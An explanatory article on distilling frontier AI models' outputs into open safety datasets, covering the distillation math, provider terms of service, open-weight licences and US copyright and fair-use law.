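# Terms of service, distillation and the legal status of frontier model outputs in open safety data

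## Distillation and the place of model outputs in safety data

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. An output is anything a model returns, such as an answer, a label, a score or a piece of reasoning. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies sell access to frontier models, the most capable of their time, but keep the models on their own servers. Their terms of service forbid customers from using the outputs to build competing models.

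Safety researchers use frontier models to write refusals (answers that decline a harmful request), label texts as harmful or harmless, or judge which of two answers is better, and they publish the results as open safety data. A dataset of refusals may therefore consist of text that someone agreed, under a provider's terms of service, not to use to train a competing model. How much that agreement matters depends partly on the law and partly on what a student model learns from the text.

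### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, working at Google, named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Averaging the predictions of several large models gave better results in tasks like speech recognition, but running them all took too much computation to serve a large number of users. The researchers wanted a small model that behaved like the large ones.

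A classifier of this kind assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the probabilities of the wrong answers contain information that the correct label alone does not. An image of a BMW has a very small chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than its chance of being mistaken for a carrot.

The trouble is that such probabilities lie so near zero that they hardly affect training. Hinton and colleagues dealt with this by adding a temperature, $T$. The teacher computes a raw score for each possible answer, called a logit, and a formula turns the logits $v_1, v_2, \ldots$ into probabilities:

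$$p_i(T)=\frac{\exp(v_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(v_j/T)}$$

At $T=1$ these are the model's ordinary probabilities. A higher $T$ flattens them, so the small ones grow. The student has logits of its own and gets probabilities $q_i(T)$ from the same formula. Training then adjusts the student to make this loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda\,T^2\sum_i p_i(T)\,\log q_i(T)\;-\;(1-\lambda)\,\log q_y(1)$$

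The sum is the cross-entropy between teacher and student, which reaches its minimum when the two sets of probabilities agree. The last term is the ordinary training loss on the correct answer $y$, used when that answer is known. This term worked best with a considerably lower weight than the first, so $\lambda$ is closer to 1 than to 0. The gradients of the first term shrink as $1/T^2$, and the factor $T^2$ corrects for this. Without it, changing the temperature would also change the balance between the two terms.

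In an experiment on handwritten digits by Hinton and colleagues, a large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one, trained the usual way, made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training data. After they corrected one number in that network (its bias against answering "3"), it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned to do so from the small probabilities the large network gave to "3" on images of other digits, so searching the training images for 3s would not have revealed that the data could teach this ability.

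A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The 2015 method distils such a model by applying the first term of the loss at every position in a text and adding up the results. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version.

### Training on text alone

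All of this requires access to the teacher's probabilities, and according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), most frontier models do not expose their logits. A paying customer mostly gets text. Distillation with access to the probabilities is usually called white-box distillation, and distillation without it is called black-box distillation, as in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025).

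Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, had worked out the recipe for text with a different aim. They wanted a small translation model to imitate a large one over whole sentences. Done in full, that means minimising

$$-\sum_{y} p(y\mid x)\,\log q(y\mid x)$$

where $x$ is the source sentence and $y$ runs over every sentence the teacher could possibly write. Nobody can compute that sum. So Kim and Rush kept only the translation that the teacher rated highest, or the nearest thing a search could find, and trained the student on it as if a person had written it. This looks crude, since that one translation held on average 1.3% of the teacher's probability for the German–English pair and 2.3% for Thai–English. Yet a student with half the layers, and half as many units in each, roughly matched the teacher.

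Training on a frontier model's answers works in much the same way. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, write the loss over a set of prompts $x$ and teacher answers $y$ as the first expression below; the second spells it out token by token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log q_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_t \log q_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\Big]$$

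Here $\theta$ are the student's parameters, $y_t$ is one token of the answer, $y_{<t}$ are the answer tokens before it, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. The loss includes only the answer's tokens. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which further trains a model on example prompts paired with the answers it should give.

Take the prompt "How do I open my neighbour's lock?" and the answer "Sorry, I can't help with that." Suppose that the teacher could begin its answer with only four words, and that it gave them the following (invented) probabilities:

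| First word of the answer | Teacher's probability | Softened at $T=2$ | Target from the text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.64 | 0.46 | 1 |
| I | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Picking | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Sure | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0 |

A white-box student trains towards the second or third column, so its target includes both the refusal and the roughly one-in-nine chance that this teacher would have started to explain how to open the lock. A black-box student trains towards the last column, where "Sorry" is right and every other word is equally wrong. The two targets differ in the same way at each later word.

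Sending the same prompt many times narrows the gap. A customer who sent it a hundred times would get roughly 64 answers that start with "Sorry" and 11 that start to help. Kim and Rush point out that the full sum over sentences equals the average of $-\log q(y\mid x)$ over answers sampled from the teacher, so enough samples rebuild the teacher's distribution at $T=1$, though slowly. A word with a probability of one in a million would take about a million requests to appear once.

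Access to probabilities can also be partial. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an option that returns the log probability of each token in the answer, plus those of up to five of the likeliest alternatives at each position. For the lock question, that would reveal the whole second column. *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of OpenAI's APIs, still lists the option but warns that support differs between models. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user quotes an error message that rules it out for reasoning models and adds that GPT-5.1 still returned some log probabilities. Chen and colleagues therefore overstate slightly when they call the probabilities of a proprietary model like GPT-5 or Claude "strictly inaccessible", though for most purposes only the text is available.

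The newsletter Interconnects prefers the term "synthetic data" for the text-only form, because the 2015 method is not possible through a company's interface. This distinction fits the history of the term, but companies, officials and most researchers now use "distillation" for both.

A known weakness of plain copying is that the student practises continuing the teacher's sentences, but in use it has to continue its own, including any mistakes. Chen and colleagues addressed this by collecting the student's answer to each prompt before training, then training it to prefer the teacher's answer to its own. With GPT-5-Chat as teacher and four students of 3 to 14 billion parameters, this method equalled or beat a much more computationally demanding one in 15 of 16 settings and trained ten times faster. It also turned unrated answers into preference data.

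### Kinds of output in safety data

Six kinds come up again and again.

- Refusals and safe answers. Each entry pairs a risky request with an answer that declines it, or that helps without adding danger. Developers use them for supervised fine-tuning, with exactly the loss above. OpenAI's interface has a separate field for refusals, so a customer can sort them out by program.
- Harm labels. A model reads a prompt or an answer and returns a category or a score, such as "violence, 0.8". Developers train small filters on these labels, clean other datasets with them, or count how often a model under test misbehaves. OpenAI's interface can attach scores from a moderation model to both the request and the reply.
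- Preference ratings. A model compares two answers, or grades one against a written rubric. The ratings train a student directly, or train a reward model, which scores answers during later training. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of Zephyr, a small model whose makers had strong teacher models generate and rank the answers it trained on.
- Critiques. A model writes out what is wrong with an answer, often with a corrected version. The corrected version can go into fine-tuning, and the critique itself can teach a model to review.
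- Reasoning traces, the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer. In safety data they show a model working through whether and how to answer. Providers increasingly hide them. Interconnects thinks fear of distillation is the likely reason why Google quickly hid Gemini's.
- Test conversations. One model writes attacks on another, a practice called automated red teaming, and often a further model grades the replies. Van Duijn and colleagues note that the same attack prompts can later serve to fine-tune the target, which puts these data on the border between testing and training.

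These formats are not inherently safe or benign. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had Anthropic's model, Claude, produce inoffensive alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from those subjects. This is Anthropic's account of a competitor, and the motive is its inference. But the same technique teaches a model to decline a question about nerve gas, by pairing a sensitive prompt with a careful answer and training with the same loss. Anthropic says that in the same campaign DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers against rubrics and to write out the reasoning behind completed answers. At least three of the six kinds therefore appear both in safety datasets and among the outputs DeepSeek allegedly sought.

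### From provider to stranger

The lock refusal can pass through four parties, and its legal position changes at each of them.

The provider is the company that runs the teacher model and sets the terms. It holds the model's parameters, the probabilities and a log of the request. The customer might be a university group with a paid account. It accepted the terms when it signed up, chose the prompt, and receives the sentence "Sorry, I can't help with that", along with the model's name and perhaps some log probabilities. The publisher puts, say, ten thousand such prompt-response pairs online under a licence. The customer and the publisher are often the same people, but a second group that may never have had an account may also merge several collections. The stranger downloads the file and fine-tunes a model on it.

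A third party that trains a student model on the published file has only the text and any notes the publisher added. It has made no agreement with the provider, at least not over this file, and may not know which model wrote a given refusal, since ordinary refusals don't point to one source. Van Duijn and colleagues advise practitioners to check the licence of the model that generated their data as carefully as that of any human data it replaces, which may be hard for the third party to do. If the third party then releases its student and sells access, it becomes a provider too, and the student's answers can enter the next dataset.

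A breach of terms somewhere in the chain does not make distillation itself improper. Developers routinely distil their own models. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, gives the example of Google, which distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Anthropic calls distillation "widely used and legitimate" in a post accusing three Chinese companies of abusing it. OpenAI lets customers store answers for use in its own "model distillation or evals products". Three US security agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, also stressed that the technique is legitimate when they warned about six Chinese developers in September 2026, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports.

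Providers have been similarly tolerant of academic use. Toner, who runs a policy research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, told senators that outside researchers commonly distil from the major companies' models, and that people largely see this as legitimate if the researchers are not trying to compete commercially. Interconnects reports that academics and open-model builders in the United States worried a good deal about the terms until 2024, and that providers had taken no action against any smaller model builder. This evidence of custom shows that providers have tolerated such use so far, but not that they have permitted it.

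The custom also depends on why someone is distilling, but others can reuse a published dataset for different purposes. Refusals that a university group collected for a paper will work just as well for a company building a commercial chatbot. This raises the questions of whether such use is allowed and whom a provider could hold to its terms once the customer has passed the text on. Another question is whether the student learns only to refuse or also picks up some of the teacher's other abilities and traits, as the network that had never seen a 3 might suggest.

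## What providers' terms allow and forbid

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, the maker of the Grok models, let customers own the outputs they receive but restrict training on them. A university group can therefore own a model's refusal of a request about locks and still break a contract by fine-tuning a chatbot on it.

### Who owns an output

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover personal ChatGPT accounts, assign to the user all of OpenAI's "right, title, and interest, if any" in an output. The words "if any" allow for the possibility that nobody holds copyright in machine-written text. Business customers get the same assignment under an agreement dated 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make an exception for speech. Users receive no rights in ChatGPT's side of a voice conversation and may not distribute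 it as a standalone recording, so they could not publish a set of spoken refusals.

Anthropic assigns its rights in outputs "subject to" the customer's compliance with its terms, both in its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and in its *Commercial Terms of Service*, which govern businesses and anyone with an API key. Read strictly, this means a customer who trained a model the terms forbid would not receive whatever rights Anthropic had in the outputs. The condition seems to matter little for business customers, because in the same clause Anthropic disclaims any rights it receives in their content.

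Google claims no ownership of what Gemini writes in its consumer app, developer API or cloud platform, according to a draft review of AI tools' terms by the Apache Software Foundation (2026), a non-profit that oversees open-source software projects. The review also found that xAI's users keep ownership of their prompts and Grok's answers.

### From competing models to any model

OpenAI forbids consumers to "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". ConductAtlas' *No Use of Output to Compete with OpenAI* (2026) records the same words in the terms for European users. OpenAI defines neither "develop" nor "compete", though a company that sells a rival chatbot plainly competes. A doctoral student's model that only the examiners run plausibly does not, but one posted for free download might, since people can use it instead of a paid one.

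Business customers, including all API users, face the same ban with two exceptions. They may fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its services. They may also train models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", as long as they do not distribute those models or offer them commercially to others. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* of May 2025 sets out both exceptions, and the company's older *Business Terms* contain them in nearly the same words.

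That last condition is awkward for safety researchers, who usually want to publish their classifiers. Publishing one does not automatically break the agreement, because the underlying ban covers only models that compete with OpenAI's products. But OpenAI has its own moderation model, and a harm filter that anyone can download does much the same job, so it could count as a competing model.

Anthropic has three overlapping rules. Business customers may not access Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". Consumers may not develop competing products, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models", which could mean any model or only one that belongs to a competing product. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to both groups and is stricter, because it forbids them to "use outputs to train an AI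 model" without prior authorisation and doesn't limit this to competing models. ConductAtlas, which dates the current version of the policy to 12 November 2026, has a machine-written summary that mistakenly switches between "other AI models" and "competing AI models".

Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) barred customers from using its services "to develop machine learning models or related technology" of any kind. The rule for developers is now narrower. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* bar only models that compete with the services and attempts to "extract or replicate any component" of them, and ConductAtlas lists both bans in its 2026 record. Google's general terms, which ConductAtlas dates to May 2026, still forbid consumers to use its AI-generated content to develop any machine-learning models.

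xAI's consumer clause, which appears in ConductAtlas' *Prohibition On Competing Model Development* (2026), forbids customers from building rival models or services with Grok or its outputs, scraping or reselling inputs or outputs, and "distilling model data". The last phrase is undefined and not limited to competitors. Read alone, it could cover a student who trains a spam filter on Grok's labels, but in context it looks more like another term for copying Grok.

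The exact wording of the terms matters when a dataset is reused for a new purpose. Suppose a group collects a thousand Claude answers to test how well Claude refuses, then decides a year later to fine-tune a model on them. Anthropic's commercial clause hardly applies, because the group did not access Claude to build anything. The Usage Policy does apply, because it covers the use of outputs regardless of why they were collected. OpenAI's and xAI's clauses also cover the use of outputs. Google's API clause covers using "the Services", so a group that did the same with Google's outputs would have some room to argue that the clause does not apply.

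OpenAI's May 2025 agreement lists the sections that stay in force after the contract ends, and the section with the competing-model clause is not among them. A customer that closed its account and then trained a model on its saved outputs could cite that list to argue that the clause no longer applied. Anthropic's commercial terms do not list their competing-model clause either, but they keep in force any provision that must survive to serve its essential purpose.

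### Helping others and asking permission

Of the four providers, only Anthropic expressly forbids helping someone else train a competing model. Its business customers may not "support any third party's attempt" to do so, and consumers may not help another person use Claude for it. OpenAI forbids consumers to assist with reverse engineering but has no equivalent clause about training. It requires business customers to hold their end users to the competing-model clause.

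For people who publish open safety data, this may be the most important difference between the providers. Someone who posts ten thousand Claude refusals with a script for fine-tuning a chatbot would struggle to deny supporting anyone who runs the script. Someone who posts the same file as the raw results of a paper on refusals has a better case, because they know of no particular attempt to train a model on it. But Anthropic's wording does not mention knowledge or intent, so the publisher would be relying on a sensible reading of the terms.

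None of these clauses exempts research. Anthropic's commercial clause and Usage Policy both allow exceptions with the company's approval, though an earlier version of the policy prohibited training a model on "prompts and results" with no provision for approval. OpenAI's clause has no approval step, but a signed order form overrides the standard text of its business agreement, so a university with some bargaining power could negotiate an exception. xAI's clause and the one in Google's API terms have no approval step either.

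### Anthropic's help page

Anthropic's support page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* begins by forbidding customers to use Claude's outputs to train or develop AI models "without our written permission". But further down, it lets them use outputs to "train models that don't compete with Anthropic's own models". Its examples include systems for sentiment analysis, summarisation and content categorisation, and a harm classifier is one of the last kind.

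The list of prohibited uses that follows includes general-purpose chatbots, models for open-ended text generation, and "Using Outputs as training targets for models".

In machine learning, a target is the output a model is trained to produce. If Claude reads a message and returns "violence, 0.8", and a small model is trained to return 0.8 for that message, Claude's output is the target. Taken literally, this entry therefore forbids the classifiers that Anthropic allows a few lines earlier.

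One way to reconcile the two is to read "targets" in its technical sense and let customers use outputs as training inputs. A developer could ask Claude for five hundred angry reviews and five hundred cheerful ones, then train a sentiment tool on them, using the labels from the request. For a harm classifier, Claude could write borderline messages and people could label them. This reading gives every line of the page some effect, but it makes the permission for summarisation tools nearly useless, since developers who train a summariser want model-written summaries as the targets. It would probably also surprise most developers who read the page.

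Alternatively, the entry may cover only what its heading covers. The list follows a sentence about models that are "competitive with Anthropic's own", so "training targets" would mean teaching a competing model to imitate Claude's answers, which is distillation in the usual sense. Labels for a small filter would then be allowed. This reading seems likelier, and it fits Anthropic's stated worries that models trained on Claude's outputs will lack Anthropic's safety measures and that customers will use its investment to build direct competitors. A filter that sorts messages into harmful and harmless raises little concern on either point.

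Even on this reading, a customer has to decide whether the help page is the written permission or only describes the kind of project Anthropic would approve. The commercial terms make the Usage Policy part of the contract but do not mention the help page. A group that plans to publish a classifier trained on Claude's labels would be wise to ask Anthropic first.

### Personal accounts, cloud platforms and the cost of a breach

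OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set stricter terms for consumers than for businesses, and some of the extra restrictions don't concern model training. OpenAI forbids consumers to extract outputs "automatically or programmatically". Anthropic bars automated access except through an API key or with its explicit permission. A script that sends ten thousand risky prompts through a personal subscription therefore breaks the contract even if no one trains a model on the outputs. Building a sizeable safety dataset requires an API or business account.

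Buying access through an intermediary does not loosen the rules much. Anthropic bars customers who reach Claude through Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, from training competing models "except as expressly approved", and its Usage Policy explicitly covers people who use Claude through cloud providers and resellers. The contracts that the reseller Carahsoft passes on contain the same clauses as OpenAI's and Anthropic's own contracts. But the version of the terms may differ. The Apache Software Foundation found that the terms for Claude on Google's Vertex AI platform date from March 2024 and that customers accept them by clicking through a console, so it advises customers to check the text they are shown. Microsoft Azure customers who publish outputs of OpenAI's models must disclose that an AI wrote them.

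Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* restrict customers of its cloud platform to testing and evaluation and forbid them to "disclose Generated Output to a third party" unless Google permits it in writing. Some preview models, including Gemini 3 Flash, are exempt on Google's enterprise platform. A safety team testing a non-exempt preview model may run its attacks but needs Google's written permission to share the replies with third parties. The Apache review also found that Google bars both customers and third parties from training on answers Gemini has grounded in Google Search results.

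The first risk for a customer who breaks the clause is losing the account. Anthropic's commercial terms limit damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months and exclude lost profits. OpenAI's agreement of May 2025 has a similar cap but lifts it for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and allows claims for lost profits when a customer breaks the restrictions. Under these terms, a group that spent $500 on API calls might owe Anthropic at most about $500, while OpenAI could try to lift the cap by arguing that the group trained a rival on purpose. Both companies can also seek an order to stop the conduct.

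### Open-weight licences

A group can avoid the terms of service by generating its data with an open-weight model on its own computers. The model's licence then applies instead, and some licences also restrict how outputs may be used.

Meta's licence for Llama 2 (2023) prohibited using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model. Refusals written by Llama 2 could train a model derived from Llama 2, or a small classifier that is not a large language model, but not a rival chatbot. With Llama 3.1 in 2024, Meta replaced this ban with a requirement that anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama's outputs begin its name with "Llama". The Apache Software Foundation still counts Llama 4 among the models whose licences restrict the use of outputs to improve other models. The naming rule is awkward for datasets that mix several teachers, because a student trained on refusals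 from five models, one of them a recent Llama, would have to carry Llama's name if distributed.

Alibaba's research licence for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small coding model, allows training on the model's outputs. Anyone who distributes a model trained this way must display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" in its documentation. The licence also forbids commercial use.

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences are much simpler. They require little more than keeping the copyright notice when passing on the model, and they do not mention outputs. DeepSeek released its early coding model and the original V3 under its own licence, whose use restrictions also cover anything done with the outputs. It later switched to MIT for R1, V3.2 and V4-Pro. Microsoft's Phi-4 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 also carry the MIT licence, and Google moved to Apache 2.0 with Gemma 4. OpenAI uses Apache 2.0 for its open-weight model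 GPT-OSS 20B. A researcher may therefore train any model on a refusal generated by GPT-OSS, while the same refusal from OpenAI's API would fall under the competing-model clause.

Releases from the same model family can have quite different conditions, so the Apache review approves only exact versions. Moonshot's Kimi K2 models have a lightly modified MIT licence, whose extra condition applies to very large commercial products and does not restrict outputs. Kimi K3 has a stricter licence with an exemption for internal use, which a company loses if it makes K3's outputs available to others. Alibaba released the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 under Apache 2.0 but wrote a custom licence for the largest model in the family.

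These licences cover the weights, while DeepSeek's terms of service apply to anyone using its own app or API. Those terms give users the rights to their outputs but require anyone who publishes outputs to check them and label them as AI-generated.

### Four safety artefacts under the four sets of terms

The table applies the clauses to a university group with no special permission. The group has an API account, or a consumer account for xAI, and publishes whatever it makes. The refusals and ratings are used to train a general chat model.

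Test transcripts are the easiest case, because publishing them does not train a model. But red-teamers try to bypass a model's safeguards. OpenAI forbids customers to bypass its "protective measures or safety mitigations", and Anthropic forbids jailbreaking without prior authorisation. The transcript of a successful attack may therefore be evidence of a breach.

It is unclear whether developers may use a frontier model as a judge. A team that has GPT score ten versions of its chatbot and releases the best one has arguably used GPT's outputs to develop a model, even though it trained no version on them.

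| Artefact | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm classifier trained on model labels | **Unclear.** Allowed while it stays in-house. Once published, it loses the exception and may compete with OpenAI's moderation model. | **Unclear.** Anthropic permits content categorisation systems but prohibits outputs as training targets. | **Allowed.** A small filter does not compete with the Gemini API, though a copy of Gemini's own safety filter could count as replicating a component. | **Unclear.** A filter hardly competes with xAI, but "distilling model data" may cover it. |
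| Refusals for fine-tuning | **Forbidden.** A released chat model is the plainest case of a competitor. | **Forbidden.** Chatbots are on the list of prohibited uses, and the Usage Policy covers any model. | **Forbidden.** The student competes with Gemini. | **Forbidden.** The student competes with Grok, and this is distillation on any reading. |
| Preference ratings | **Forbidden** for the chat model. A reward model that stays in-house may count as a classifier. | **Forbidden.** Ratings are outputs too, and the help page has no exception for them. | **Forbidden.** Grading answers is a way of using the service to develop a rival. | **Forbidden.** The ban covers any output. |
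| Published test transcript | **Allowed.** The customer owns it, unless it comes from a voice conversation. | **Allowed.** The customer owns it, and a test record is weak support for anyone's training. | **Allowed** for ordinary answers. On Google Cloud, **forbidden** for preview models that Google has not exempted. | **Allowed.** The user owns it and resells nothing, though automated collection may count as scraping. |

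## Copyright in model outputs and in datasets made from them

A provider's terms may say that customers own an output, but those terms bind only the provider and the customer. Copyright also binds people who never agreed to the terms. If OpenAI or a university group held a copyright in a refusal, it could sue a stranger who copied the refusal into a training set. If nobody holds a copyright, the provider mostly has to rely on its contracts, which the stranger never agreed to.

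In a safety dataset, the model's answers, the prompts, any human edits, and the choice and order of the entries could each carry a copyright. A provider might also claim rights in the model's weights or its training text.

### The human-authorship rule

US copyright covers "original works of authorship", but the Copyright Act does not define an author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with a program, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). Under the Act, authors own their copyright from the moment of creation, usually keep it for life plus 70 years, pass rights on to a spouse or children, and sign when they transfer it, none of which a machine does. The court did not treat any one of these as essential to authorship, since married women in the nineteenth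 century wrote copyrighted books while the law barred them from owning the copyrights. But the judges thought the provisions as a whole made sense only if authors were human.

Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had made and used the machine, but he raised this too late for the court to decide it. For model outputs, this is the more interesting argument, since a provider makes the model and a customer uses it. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on 2 March 2026, without comment, as Bomboy reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026). Declining an appeal does not endorse the ruling, and the Court could still take up human authorship in another case.

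The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) concludes that, with current technology, prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them authors of the output. The Office asked Gemini for a photo of a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The picture included the cat and the pipe but not the highly detailed wood the prompt requested. The prompt did not specify the cat's breed or pose, or the human hand that appeared holding the paper. The same prompt produced a very different picture the second time. In the Office's view, repeatedly rewriting the prompt would not make the user an author, because each attempt produces another result the user does not control, and choosing a favourite is not authorship.

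The US Copyright Office left open the possibility of changing its view if prompts come to give users more control. Courts can disagree with the Office, but its view matters in practice because US authors generally have to go through registration before they can sue.

The law review article *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) argues that providers have no better claim to copyright in a model's outputs than their customers do. A developer influences a model's answers by choosing the training data and methods, but that influence is at least as far removed from the words of a particular answer as a customer's prompt is. Anthropic's staff may decide that Claude should decline questions about nerve gas, but Claude generates the wording of the refusal. A stock refusal might be an exception if an employee wrote a full paragraph that the model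 learned to repeat word for word, because that paragraph would have a human author.

Some outputs are also too short for copyright. The Copyright Office's regulations exclude short phrases, so anyone could copy "Sorry, I can't help with that" or a label such as "violence, 0.8", even if a person had written it.

### Prompts, edits and the choice of entries

People write some of the text in safety datasets, and they or their employers hold the copyright if it is original enough. A two-page story that a red-teamer invents to trick a model into explaining lock-picking is protected like any other story. Others can still use the trick, because copyright does not cover methods. Henderson and Lemley suggest that a sufficiently creative prompt might even give its writer a claim over the answer, as a work derived from the prompt, but a plain question such as "How do I open my neighbour's lock?" would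 not be creative enough.

Human work put into a model also keeps its protection where it is still recognisable in the output. The Copyright Office describes an artist who drew a mask with roses and had an AI system turn the drawing into a realistic picture. The Office registered the picture, but only for the parts of the drawing that were still visible. By the same logic, a clinician who writes an answer to a question about self-harm and asks a model to shorten it would hold rights in whatever wording survives.

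A researcher who creatively rewrites half of a model's answer can claim copyright in the rewritten half but not in the rest. Fixing typos creates no copyright. This distinction is hard to apply to published datasets because they rarely record which words a person changed. Someone who wants to copy only the unprotected text may therefore be unable to identify it.

A collection is copyrightable if its selection or arrangement is creative, even when the items in it have no copyright. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Supreme Court refused protection to a telephone directory because listing every subscriber alphabetically took no creativity, and the work of compiling it did not count. Authors Alliance's *Copyrightability and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of *Zarya of the Dawn*, a graphic novel with human-written text and images from the AI service Midjourney. The Copyright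 Office accepted the book as a copyrightable work but excluded the individual images.

Two groups might each publish 10,000 model-written refusals. One takes its prompts from a public list and posts every answer. The other reads 50,000 answers, keeps those that decline without lecturing the user, and sorts them into its own categories. Only the second group has a plausible copyright in its collection, and it would be a thin one. Others could still copy any refusal, or a few hundred of them, into a different dataset, because a compilation right does not cover the individual entries. Spending $20,000 on API calls would not strengthen either group's claim. An automatic filter that keeps every answer scoring above 0.9 would not add much either, since Henderson and Lemley think any protection would cover only deliberate, individual filtering decisions. A dataset licence therefore covers little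 copyright-protected material when a model wrote most of the text.

### Claims through the weights or the training data

A provider could argue, more indirectly, that an answer is a derivative work of the model's weights, as a film based on a novel is a derivative work of the novel. Copying the film can infringe the novelist's rights, so copying the answer might infringe a copyright in the weights, even if the person who copied it never saw them.

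This argument requires the weights to have a copyright of their own, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that they do. An automated process sets the numbers, and the Copyright Act excludes any "procedure, process, system, [or] method of operation". The best reply is that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros of a compiled program, which people can't read either. But the comparison favours people who copy in one respect, because a programmer writes the source code that becomes object code, whereas nobody writes an earlier version of the weights.

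Even if copyright protects a model's weights, that would not make its outputs derivative works, because a derivative work has to be substantially similar to the original. A refusal such as "Sorry, I can't help with that" doesn't resemble a file of several hundred billion numbers. Similarity seems to be the weakest step in the argument, and this objection applies however courts rule on protection for weights.

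The claim based on training data has the same weakness and some others. Most of the data belongs to other people, so the provider could claim copyright only in its selection. Variant's *License to Distill* points out that a model's answers do not reveal which works the provider selected or how it organised them. Variant is an investment firm that sees distillation as a counterweight to a monopoly on frontier AI, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Henderson and Lemley reach the same one. They also consider a provider that writes its own training texts and makes the model memorise them. The provider would then own those texts, but it would have to argue that a model is a compressed copy of its training data, as authors suing AI companies do.

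Copyright probably does cover the remaining candidate, the software that runs the model, but API customers never receive that software and distillers don't need it.

### What a provider gives away

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms assign the customer the provider's rights in outputs, "if any", without promising that such rights exist. Under US law the provider probably has none to transfer, and the assignment cannot make a customer the author of text that has no author. Henderson and Lemley call the assignment "somewhat inconsequential".

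If a court somewhere decided that a provider held rights in its model's answers, OpenAI's assignment of those rights to a customer would make it hard for OpenAI to enforce them against that customer. The assignment does not give customers rights against each other. OpenAI warns that other users may receive similar output and that the assignment does not cover their output, so two groups that receive identical refusals can both publish them.

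Anthropic transfers any rights it has in outputs to customers on the condition that they comply with its terms. This condition probably changes little in the United States, where Anthropic would have no rights to withhold. In a country that recognises some right in computer-generated text, it could leave Anthropic with a copyright claim that OpenAI gives up in its terms. Google only promises not to claim ownership, which is weaker than transferring a right.

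### Fair use

Someone who trains on a model's refusal needs no copyright defence if copyright doesn't protect that refusal. Fair use matters if a court finds that the provider holds some right in the output, or if the dataset contains human-written answers that the student model's developer has no licence to use. US courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, including whether it is "transformative"; the nature of the original; how much was copied; and the effect on the market for the original.

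The closest case to distillation does not involve a language model. Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service, adds short summaries called headnotes to court decisions. The startup Ross Intelligence built a rival search tool and trained it on question-and-answer memos that a contractor had prepared using those headnotes. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas found that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Federal Judge Rules Legal Research Startup ROSS Infringed Westlaw’s Copyrights* (2025). Bibas counted two of the four fair use factors in Ross's favour, because headnotes are not very creative and Ross did not show them to its users. He counted the other two against Ross because it had copied the headnotes to compete with Westlaw, and he gave most weight to the effect on the market.

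On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld Thomson Reuters' copyright win over Ross Intelligence. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Ross lost even though it had asked the court to consider that its search engine "produced only non-infringing outputs", in the wording of *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's page tracking the case. The ordinary deadline for a petition to the Supreme Court falls in late December 2026.

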